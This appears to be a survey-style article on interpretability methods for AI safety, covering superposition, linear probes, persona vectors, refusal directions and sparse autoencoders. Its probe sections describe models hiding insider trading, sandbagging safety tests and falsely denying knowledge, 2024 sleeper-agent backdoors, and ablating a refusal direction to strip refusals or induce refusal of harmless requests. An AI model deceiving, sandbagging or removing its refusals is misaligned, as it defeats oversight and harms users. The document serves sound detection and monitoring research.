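# Finding interpretable features behind safety behaviours when neurons respond to unrelated concepts

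## Neurons, features and how signals get mixed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. AI safety researchers use it to look for the signals inside language models that produce refusals, lies or flattery. If they find such a signal, a developer can monitor it while the model runs, or check whether further training removed an unwanted behaviour or merely hid it. The natural place to start is the neuron, a small unit that outputs a single number for each piece of text the model processes. But many neurons output large numbers for several unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron that responds to harmful requests may also respond to medical text, so an observer can't tell from its output alone which of the two is present.

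### Inside a transformer

Most well-known language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of usually thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes updates and adds them to it. This running total is called the residual stream. The model uses its final value to compute which token is likely to come next.

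A layer makes two updates. Its attention module brings in information from other tokens, such as the noun that a pronoun refers to. Its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November 2026, write the contents of the stream as a sum:

residual stream after layer L = initial token vector + all attention updates up to L + all MLP updates up to L

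Their version leaves out a normalisation step, which mostly rescales the terms for a given input. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term and see what changes.

The MLP block consists of neurons, generally many more of them than the stream has entries. Given the residual-stream vector x, a neuron outputs

a = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is the neuron's list of input weights and b is a constant. The dot product w · x multiplies each weight by the matching entry of x and adds up the results. The function σ is nonlinear. The classic choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The number a is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*), so only the amount of that vector can change from one token to the next.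 Many newer models use gated MLP blocks, in which a neuron's output is the product of two terms and can be positive or negative.

### Directions and projections

If two neurons have activations 2 and 1 on a token, the pair (2, 1) is a point on a plane with one axis for each neuron. With thousands of neurons, the space has thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. A direction is a fixed arrow in this space, here always of length 1. Projecting an activation onto a direction means taking the dot product of the two. For the direction (0.8, 0.6), the activation (2, 1) gives 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, which is how far the activation extends along that arrow. Reading a single neuron is a special case of projection, since projecting onto (1, 0) gives the output of neuron 1 and ignores neuron 2.

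So a detector for a concept can be any weighted mixture of neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is that models do encode concepts this way, with a direction for each concept and a projection onto it that measures how strongly the concept is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this. A neuron begins by computing a dot product, so it can detect a concept that lies along a direction in one step, whereas a nonlinear encoding would take several layers to decode. The paper also cites a result on word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

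In the strong version of the hypothesis, directions are the best description of every concept, and an activation is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. In the weak version, this holds only for some concepts. The evidence favours the weak version. Detectors built from single directions work for a wide range of concepts, but some concepts need more than one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, recounts experiments in which the days of the week lay on a circle inside two language models, and a circle needs at least two dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

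### What counts as a polysemantic neuron, and as a feature

People use both terms loosely. Barez and colleagues define them precisely, starting from a concept, which is a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, such as a dog, the colour red, or something people have no word for.

Under their definition, a neuron is polysemantic if it activates strongly both on text containing one concept and on text containing another, distinct concept, and if changing those activations alters the model's behaviour in ways tied to both. The formal wording requires only that the concepts be distinct, but in practice researchers reserve the term for concepts that look unrelated to a human. The causal condition excludes concepts that a neuron responds to without affecting the model's behaviour. For example, if a neuron fires on medical text, among other things, but nothing later in the model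 uses what it adds there, someone who only collected the passages on which it fires would call it polysemantic. Under this definition, its response to medical text doesn't count.

In the same survey, a feature is a geometric structure in the activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and also causally affects it. These structures can be circles or curved surfaces, though most methods look for directions. Because the definition requires a causal effect, a direction whose projection rises whenever a user asks for something dangerous is only a candidate until someone pushes the activations along it, or removes it, and sees the model's behaviour change as expected.

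A feature that passes that test may still be only part of what produces the behaviour. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that can steer a model towards or away from refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that this direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, since a model may encode refusal across several layers and components, and other structures that researchers have not identified may also play a causal role.

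### Features at an angle to the neurons

Neurons can mix concepts for two different reasons, and a small example with invented numbers shows both. The example has two neurons and, at first, two features. A harmful request of strength 1 produces the activations (0.8, 0.6), and chemistry homework of strength 1 produces (0.6, −0.8).

Both neurons respond to both features. Neuron 1 outputs 0.8 for the harmful request and 0.6 for chemistry homework, so homework at strength 1.4 produces 0.84, a higher output than the harmful request. The two neurons together still preserve all the information. The two feature directions are at right angles, because their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so projecting onto the harmful direction gives 1 for the harmful request and 0 for chemistry homework of any strength. This also works when the features are mixed. A harmful request of strength 1 inside chemistry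 homework of strength 2 produces (2, −1), and the projection is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.

In this case the neurons are polysemantic only because the features lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Shi and colleagues illustrate this by taking two features that lie along the axes and rotating them by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, and reversing the rotation restores one feature per neuron.

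Whether we should expect features to line up with the axes depends on the part of the model. There is no reason to expect this in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues explain why for word vectors, and the same reasoning applies to the stream. If you transform every vector in the same way and apply the reverse transformation in the weights that read those vectors, the model computes exactly what it did before. The 500th entry of the stream is therefore no more special than any other direction. This is called a non-privileged basis, where a basis is a choice of axes.

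An MLP block is different because the function σ acts on each neuron's number separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the axes are part of the computation, and researchers call them a privileged basis. This makes training more likely to align features with neurons, but Elhage and colleagues found that features often don't align. They use the word "neuron" only for axes in a privileged basis, since it makes no sense to ask what entry 500 of the residual stream means.

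### More features than dimensions

Now let the same two neurons carry a third feature, medical text, along the direction (−0.28, 0.96).

| Feature, at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection onto the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Chemistry homework | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Medical text | −0.28 | 0.96 | 0.352 |

Neuron 2 responds more to medical text than to a harmful request, so any threshold on neuron 2 that flags the request will also flag the medical text. The projection is 1 for the harmful request and 0 and 0.352 for the other two inputs, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the request.

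The separation is fragile, though. Medical text of strength 1.5, perhaps a passage dense with clinical terms, reads 1.5 × 0.352 = 0.528 and raises a false alarm. Moving the threshold up to 0.7 would silence it, at the price of missing a harmful request of strength 0.6. Shi and colleagues give the general formula for such a reading. It contains a signal, which comes from the feature of interest, and cross-talk, which comes from every other feature whose direction overlaps with the direction of the readout. Here

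reading = 1 × harmful strength + 0 × chemistry strength + 0.352 × medical strength

Choosing a different direction only moves the cross-talk from one feature to the other. The direction (0.96, 0.28) is at right angles to medical text, so it gives a reading of exactly 0 for medical text and still gives 0.936 for a harmful request. But the reading for chemistry homework, which was 0 along the old direction, is now 0.352. No direction in the plane can be at right angles to both chemistry and medical text, because those two features already span the plane.

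Different inputs can produce the same activations in these two neurons, and no method can tell them apart from those activations alone. For example, a document with medical text at strength 1 and chemistry at strength 0.936 produces activations of about (0.28, 0.21), and so does a faint harmful request of strength 0.352 on its own.

This second kind of mixing is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap. Reading along the right direction removes the mixing completely when features are only at an angle to the neurons, but under superposition it only reduces it. The amount of interference left depends on which other features are active.

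### Why a network might accept the interference

This arrangement can reduce errors because most concepts are rare. Most text contains no medicine, no chemistry and no harmful request. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, in which a network has a single number to store two features, each present with probability p and independent of the other. If the network stores only the first feature, it makes an error whenever the second is present, which happens with probability p. It could instead store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. It then makes errors only when both are present and cancel to zero. This happens with probability p² and produces two errors, so the expected number of errors is 2p². Sharing the number therefore produces fewer errors whenever p is below one half. If each feature appears in one text out of a hundred, sharing produces an average of 0.0002 errors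 per text, fifty times fewer than the 0.01 from storing only one feature.

Elhage and colleagues observed such arrangements emerging during training. They trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the end to filter out small amounts of interference. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

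Larger networks have far more room than this. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that for a plain projection to recover every feature to within a fixed error, a layer's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of features, but with nearly the square of the number active at the same moment. In theory, a layer could therefore hold a very large number of concepts, provided each text involves only a few of them. These results describe what is possible and don't establish what training produces in a large model.

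### Where the idea came from, and how far it holds

Researchers observed long ago that one unit can respond to several things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the possibility in the neural-network literature as far back as a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, and notes that neuroscientists usually call the phenomenon mixed selectivity. The current debate starts with *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and described a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They could find no subtle property that cats and cars share. The neuron responded to whiskers, to furry legs and to shiny bonnets. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to tracing how a network works, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine one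 by one. Olah and colleagues thought the cause was that the network spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably to fit more features into the neurons it has, and they called this superposition.

Two years later, Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen in toy models, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues list it as one. The main evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Polysemantic neurons are common, but features that don't align with individual neurons would produce them even without superposition. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of directions, have found millions of interpretable candidate features, but they can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

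Neurons can also become polysemantic in a third way, by chance, even when there are enough dimensions and the features aren't tilted. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) trained small networks with at least as many neurons as features, and with a penalty that pushed each feature towards a single neuron. With random initial weights, one neuron happens to match a given feature slightly better than the others, and training tends to amplify that difference until the neuron carries the feature alone. The same neuron may happen to be the best match for two features. With m neurons, the probability of this is 1/m for any pair of features, and in half of those cases the two features take opposite signs and can share the neuron without interfering with each other. For n features, this predicts about n²/4m polysemantic neurons, which is 64 for 256 features in 256 neurons,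 and still 4 with 4,096 neurons. The experiments matched this prediction. However, each input contained only one feature, so sharing a neuron never made the network perform worse. Features that often occur together might well not end up sharing.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from each cause. Measurements of neuron sharing are also open to doubt. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looks at neurons that fire both for the "bank" that holds money and for the "bank" of a river. It found that most of the shared neurons encode the word itself, whatever its sense, though standard metrics count them as representing two concepts. Only a small remainder looked like real superposition. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even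 for InceptionV1, the network in which he and his *Zoom In* co-authors had described the cat-and-car neuron.

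## Finding a direction from labelled examples

Researchers who already know which behaviour they are looking for can collect texts that show it and texts that don't, then look for the direction along which the model's activations differ between the two groups. They don't need to separate the concepts mixed together in each neuron first. This is the simplest way to find a candidate feature, and it produced some of the best-known results on refusal, deception and sycophancy. Its main weakness is that the two groups of texts can also differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour.

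### From pairs of texts to a direction

The first step is to write the labelled texts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give a full example for deception, using the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 306 true statements, such as one about Pluto becoming a dwarf planet in 2006, and built two conversations around each. The opening instructions tell the model that it is an honest assistant in one conversation and a deceptive assistant in the other. In both, the user asks for a fact and the reply is the same statement, cut off five words before its end so that the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely.

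They then ran every conversation through the model and recorded the residual stream at the tokens of the reply. They left out the tokens of the instructions because the word "deceptive" appears there and would reveal the label. Each layer produces one vector per token, so a researcher also has to choose whether to use a single token's vector or average several. The better choice depends on where in the text the behaviour appears. Averaging worked better for recognising high-stakes situations, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. For sycophantic replies, which differed from candid ones mainly in the final word, the last token worked better.

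The direction itself takes one subtraction:

d = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

The difference of means, d, is the mean activation of one labelled group minus the mean activation of the other. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share. For example, if both conversations in a pair mention Pluto, the mention adds the same amount to both means and doesn't change d. Dividing d by its length gives a direction of length 1, and projecting a new activation onto that direction gives a number for how far the activation lies along it.

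A model with 32 layers yields 32 such directions. To choose one, researchers compute each direction from part of the data and test it on the rest. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the behaviour gets a higher reading than a random text without it. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means that texts without the behaviour tend to get the higher readings. Bajwa and Poesio took the earliest layer with the highest score, which was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. The choice for deception was not clear-cut, since every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. Because the best of 32 scores is partly luck, the final test needs texts that were not used to compute the directions or to choose the layer.

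### Linear probes

The alternative to subtracting means is to train a linear probe, usually by logistic regression. The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the activation, w a list of weights, b a constant and p the estimated probability that the behaviour is present. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for texts with the behaviour and close to 0 for the others. The weights w also form a direction, but often a different one from the mean difference.

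The two-neuron example from the previous section shows why. A harmful request had the direction (0.8, 0.6) and medical text (−0.28, 0.96). Suppose half the harmful texts in the training data contain medical text of strength 1, and so do half the harmless ones. Medical text then adds the same amount to both means, so the mean difference is exactly (0.8, 0.6). Projecting the texts onto this direction gives 0 or 0.352 for the harmless ones and 1 or 1.352 for the harmful ones. A probe with only a light penalty on large weights ends up close to (0.96, 0.28), the direction at right angles to medical text. Projecting onto that direction gives 0 for every harmless text and 0.936 for every harmful one.

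The probe is the better detector here because it ignores variation unrelated to the label, although chemistry homework still raises its score for harm, since the training data contained no chemistry to discourage this. The probe is worse for changing the behaviour. Adding (0.96, 0.28) to the activations moves them by 0.936 along the harmful direction and by 0.352 along the direction for chemistry homework, (0.6, −0.8), so later layers also receive a false signal for chemistry. Adding the mean difference moves the activations only along the harmful direction.

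*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe direction a filter, from which the concept is easiest to read, and the mean difference a pattern, along which the activations move when the concept changes. The gap between the two directions varies a lot. It is commonly measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared 150 probes with their patterns, which nearly coincided with the mean differences, and found median cosine similarities of only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another. The probe weights also changed more than the patterns when the researchers retrained the probes on different parts of the data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026),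 by contrast, the two methods gave almost the same direction for compassion in two models and for honesty in one of them, with similarities of 0.94 to 0.99. The similarity was 0.80 for honesty in the other model, where the two groups of activations overlapped more.

The most careful comparison covers the directions in between as well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the formula

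w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d, scaled to length 1

Here d is the mean difference, Σ is the matrix describing how activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher sets. A small λ suppresses directions in which activations vary a lot within a group, as the probe did with medical text. A very large λ gives back the mean difference. The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models, with the strength of every intervention adjusted so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The best detectors scored 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. The best direction for steering, which means adding a direction to change what the model does, lay closer to the mean difference than the best detector did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best detector had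 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

The usual advice is to detect with a trained probe and steer with the mean difference. Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for deception and high-stakes situations, but the reverse for sycophancy, where a mean difference taken at the last token detected best and a trained probe steered best. They suspect the reversal comes from their data, in which the difference sits in the final word of the reply, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes it. Anyone who wants to use one direction for both detection and steering therefore has to test it on each.

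### How labels leak

Now suppose that half the harmful texts contain medical text of strength 1 and none of the harmless ones do. Chemistry homework is equally common in both groups and cancels. The mean difference becomes

(0.8, 0.6) + 0.5 × (−0.28, 0.96) = (0.66, 1.08)

After normalisation this is about (0.52, 0.85). Along this direction, a harmful request scores 0.93 and harmless medical text scores 0.67, compared with 0.352 for the medical text along the correct direction. The threshold of 0.5, which used to separate the two, now flags both. Testing on held-out texts from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, because medical text appears only with harmful requests there too, so the leak makes the detector look better.

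*Rift* (2026) describes a lie probe for a small Qwen model, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. When the researchers trained the probe on one subject and tested it on another, it scored a perfect 1.0 every time. But every lie prompt used the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The researchers concede that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) lists other properties that earlier probes had picked up, including negation, writing style and how probable the text was.

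The first remedy is to match the pairs. If every harmful text with medical content has a harmless partner with the same medical content, the mean difference returns to (0.8, 0.6). Matching removes only the differences that somebody thought of. The Pluto pairs have identical replies but different instructions, so the direction might represent the role the model has to play rather than an intention to deceive.

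A control set tests for a suspected confound using text that contains the confound but not the behaviour. In the example, this could be harmless medical text, where a reading of 0.67 would reveal the leak. The sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio used includes such a control. In 29% of the candid replies, the model agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify them. However, Bajwa and Poesio did not score these replies separately, and they say that their sycophancy results may partly measure agreement. For probes of malicious requests, *False Sense of Security* (2025) used another kind of control, in which a language model reworded instructions without changing their meaning.

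A related check, the control task, involves training a second probe on the same texts with random labels. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting selectivity, the difference between the two probes' accuracies. If the second probe is almost as accurate as the first, this type of probe is flexible enough to memorise its data, and the first probe's accuracy means little. The control task can't detect the medical leak, because randomising the labels also removes their correlation with medical text.

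Testing on other kinds of data is the most demanding remedy, because a shortcut that works in one collection of texts often fails in another. Many deception probes have done poorly on such tests.

### Persona vectors

Both examples in each Pluto pair give the model the same words to say. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which they computed from text that the model writes itself. The traits they studied included evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines hallucination as a tendency to make up facts to appear knowledgeable when uncertain.

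In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used one set of prompts to elicit each trait and another to suppress it, combining 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction. A second language model scored every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they discarded responses that failed on either. Without this filter, a harmless response would be labelled evil whenever the model failed to follow an instruction to be evil. They then averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each response and took the difference between the two sets' means as the trait's direction.

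They used this to follow evil and sycophancy, but not hallucination, through the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but vectors from early checkpoints still pushed the finished chat model towards the trait. This is evidence that these traits have a basis in the model well before any safety training. It also means quite different directions can produce the same behaviour.

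A persona vector may combine several features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared persona vectors with a large dictionary of directions learned by a tool related to sparse autoencoders. The closest single match was for sycophancy, with a cosine of 0.380. The evil vector overlapped with separate entries for violence, manipulation and adversarial prompts. The evil and hallucination vectors also shared an entry for elaborate, dramatic prose. That looks like a label leak, since a model playing an evil character may write more dramatically than one giving ordinary answers.

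### Probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research developed the design behind the Pluto pairs in 2025. They trained a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on scenarios very unlike its training data, in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports that the probe scored above 0.96 on scenarios like these. But it sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and later researchers found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

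Later tests gave weaker results. Bajwa and Poesio repeated the design on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a set of 742 role-play examples, their best probe scored 0.706, against 0.964 for the original. They think the model's size is a plausible reason. Natarajan and colleagues tried the original prompts on Gemma 2 9B, where the probe averaged 0.689 across ten datasets. On a dataset that pressures the model to lie about facts it has learned, the probe scored 0.374, worse than chance.

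To find out what affected performance, they trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, and the layer only 2.7%. The best single wording raised the average to 0.721. Picking the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results, so this is an upper limit rather than an estimate of performance on new data. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Honest and deceptive responses are therefore easy to separate within a dataset, although some of those near-perfect scores may rest on leaks. It is harder to find a direction that works on a dataset the probe has never seen.

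There is some evidence that such a direction exists. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but a probe trained on one kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on other kinds of truth and falsehood. A single probe trained on all kinds together did well on all of them. So the model's activations do contain a shared direction, but examples of one kind of lie aren't enough to identify it.

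Al Zami and colleagues ran the strictest test of what the probes detect. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced themselves. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed it does know. A standard probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12, which means it nearly always ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked them well. But a check based only on whether the reply denies knowledge, with no access to the model's internals, scored 0.916, because nearly all the lies were denials.

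To keep the wording fixed, the researchers compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tried directions from the contrast between deceptive and honest role-played personas. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) had found that probes restricted to persona directions carried over better to new datasets. With the wording fixed, however, the main persona directions did no better than random ones on Llama and Qwen. The researchers then had another language model, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They put the same scripted denial after each question, so the denial was a lie only when the model could answer. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on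 a third. It seems to track whether the model knows the answer.

A good ranking is also not enough for monitoring mostly honest text. At cutoffs that flagged 1% of honest answers, each of the six detectors tested caught fewer than half the lies on every model.

Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work on a hidden behaviour that proved much easier to detect. Researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. They found a direction by taking the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This required no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the direction identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. The researchers attributed this to inputs with and without the trigger being so far apart in activation space that many directions would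 have separated them. Deception that a model learns without anyone intending it may be much less distinct in the activations.

### One refusal direction or several

The best-known result from differences of means comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared 128 harmful with 128 harmless instructions, and used 32 more of each to choose the layer and token. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, it found a single direction whose removal greatly reduced refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to discuss the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction affects refusal and is not merely correlated with it.

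It was less clear whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal, because models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the two groups of examples differ in both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a distinct direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represented the request as harmful. They also found cases in which a model internally represented an instruction as harmless but refused it anyway. The different effects of steering are better evidence that the directions represent different things than the angle between them would be. *HARC*, a training method from July 2026, couples the two directions to make a model's safety behaviour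 more robust.

Models may also represent the immorality of a request separately from its harmfulness and from refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the directions for refusal and moral disapproval and found cosines of 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. These cosines are weak evidence on their own, because unrelated directions at that token can reach 0.4 or 0.5 by chance. The paper also ran a causal test on OLMo-3, swapping parts of the activations between matched requests. Refusal responded to about as much information as a single harm direction carries, while moral judgement kept responding to more as the swapped part grew. A similar comparison in Llama suggested that refusal there draws on broader moral content, so the separation between refusal and moral judgement may depend on the model.

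In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that more than one direction controls refusal. They searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting means, and found cones of them, in which any mixture of a few basic directions with positive weights also controls refusal. They also showed that two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, because later layers are nonlinear and changing the activations along one direction can alter how strongly the other appears in those layers. Even under a stricter definition of independence that rules this out, they found several independent refusal directions.

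Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also used the difference of means but varied the examples. Their 11 categories of prompts included hate speech and help with crime, but also incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The resulting directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The style of refusal differed, with some directions producing appeals to safety or the law and others producing brief statements of confusion. After the direction for safety refusals was removed, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core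 set of features and add features of their own.

These results are consistent with each other if one direction is enough to control refusal but other directions also matter. The original experiments could not have shown whether there were others, because a difference of means gives exactly one vector for each pair of groups, however many directions the model uses.

### Behaviours that nobody labelled

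Labelled examples also limit researchers to behaviours they have already named and collected examples of. If training accidentally taught a model to recommend one company's products, directions for deception, sycophancy and refusal might not detect it, and a developer who had only those three would have no reason to look for another. A direction built from a broad label can also miss some of the behaviour the label covers. The Liars' Bench probe came from examples of deception, but it ranked false denials of knowledge as less deceptive than honest answers.

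## Separating features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train, without labelled examples, on the activations a language model produces while it processes ordinary text. The SAE learns a large set of directions such that adding up a few of them roughly rebuilds any given activation. If a model tends to recommend one company's products and represents that tendency along some direction, the direction may be in the set even though nobody collected examples of the behaviour, but researchers still have to recognise it among thousands or millions of others.

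### Encoder, dictionary and decoder

The encoder turns an activation x into m numbers, most of them zero:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

The decoder then uses those numbers to rebuild x:

x̂ = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + … + f_m v_m + c

Here w_i is a list of encoder weights, b_i is a constant called the bias, and f_i is the activation of entry i. The vector v_i is the direction that entry i stands for, c is a constant vector, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The vectors v_1 to v_m make up the dictionary, and each entry, with its weights, bias and direction, is called a latent. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that m is larger than the number of dimensions of x. Under superposition, a smaller dictionary would have too few entries to represent all the features.

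Training adjusts all the weights to lower this loss, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1‖v_1‖ + f_2‖v_2‖ + … + f_m‖v_m‖)

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, and the researcher sets its weight λ. The penalty includes the lengths ‖v_i‖ because otherwise training could lower it by halving every f_i and doubling every v_i, without switching off any latents. Barez and colleagues describe the common alternative of fixing every v_i at length 1. They also explain why the penalty adds up the activations even though the aim is to have few active latents: the number of active latents doesn't change when an activation moves slightly, so it gives training no gradient to follow.

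The three features from the two-neuron example show how the penalty can lead an autoencoder to feature directions without labels. Harmful requests lie along (0.8, 0.6), chemistry homework along (0.6, −0.8) and medical text along (−0.28, 0.96). A dictionary made of the two neuron axes and their opposites could rebuild every text exactly, but a harmful request of strength 1 would activate two latents, at 0.8 and 0.6, for a penalty of 1.4λ. A latent along the request's own direction could rebuild it alone, with an activation of 1 and a penalty of λ. Giving the other two features their own latents lowers the penalty by 0.4λ for chemistry homework and 0.24λ for medical text, again at strength 1. So if most texts contain only one of the three features, the loss is lowest when the latents lie along the three feature directions.

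The method depends on that condition. In the earlier example, a document with medical text at strength 1 and chemistry at 0.936 produced the same activations as a faint harmful request of strength 0.352. The penalty is 1.936λ for the correct description and 0.352λ for the faint harmful request. It favours the wrong description here because it amounts to an assumption that few features are present at once.

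### Shrinkage, and three ways to avoid it

Suppose training has found the three directions, and each latent's encoder weights equal its direction. Medical text of strength 1 gives dot products of 0.352 for the harmful latent, −0.936 for the chemistry latent and 1 for the medical latent. A ReLU alone would set only the negative number to zero, leaving the harmful latent active at 0.352. With a bias of −0.5, the three numbers become −0.148, −1.436 and 0.5, and after the ReLU they are 0, 0 and 0.5. Only the medical latent is now active, but its value is 0.5 instead of 1, so the rebuilt activation, (−0.14, 0.48), is half as long as it should be.

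Researchers call this shrinkage, and the L1 penalty causes it even when there is no cross-talk to remove. If a text contains one feature of strength s and its latent is active at f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, every activation ends up 0.5 too low, as in the example. Weak signals lose the largest fraction of their strength. A harmful request of strength 0.6 would produce an activation of only 0.1.

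Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the ReLU with JumpReLU, which outputs zero for numbers below a threshold and leaves numbers above it unchanged. With no bias and a threshold of 0.5, medical text of strength 1 gives 0, 0 and 1, so the reconstruction is exact, and a harmful request of strength 0.6 reads 0.6. Each latent learns its own threshold. The penalty now counts the active latents directly. To get around the missing slope, the researchers estimated one from the numbers very close to each threshold.

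In tests on Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt the activations more accurately than Gated SAEs at any given level of sparsity, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs, described below. Gated SAEs are an earlier remedy for shrinkage that use one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to decide how strongly. Human and automated raters found randomly chosen latents of all three types about equally interpretable.

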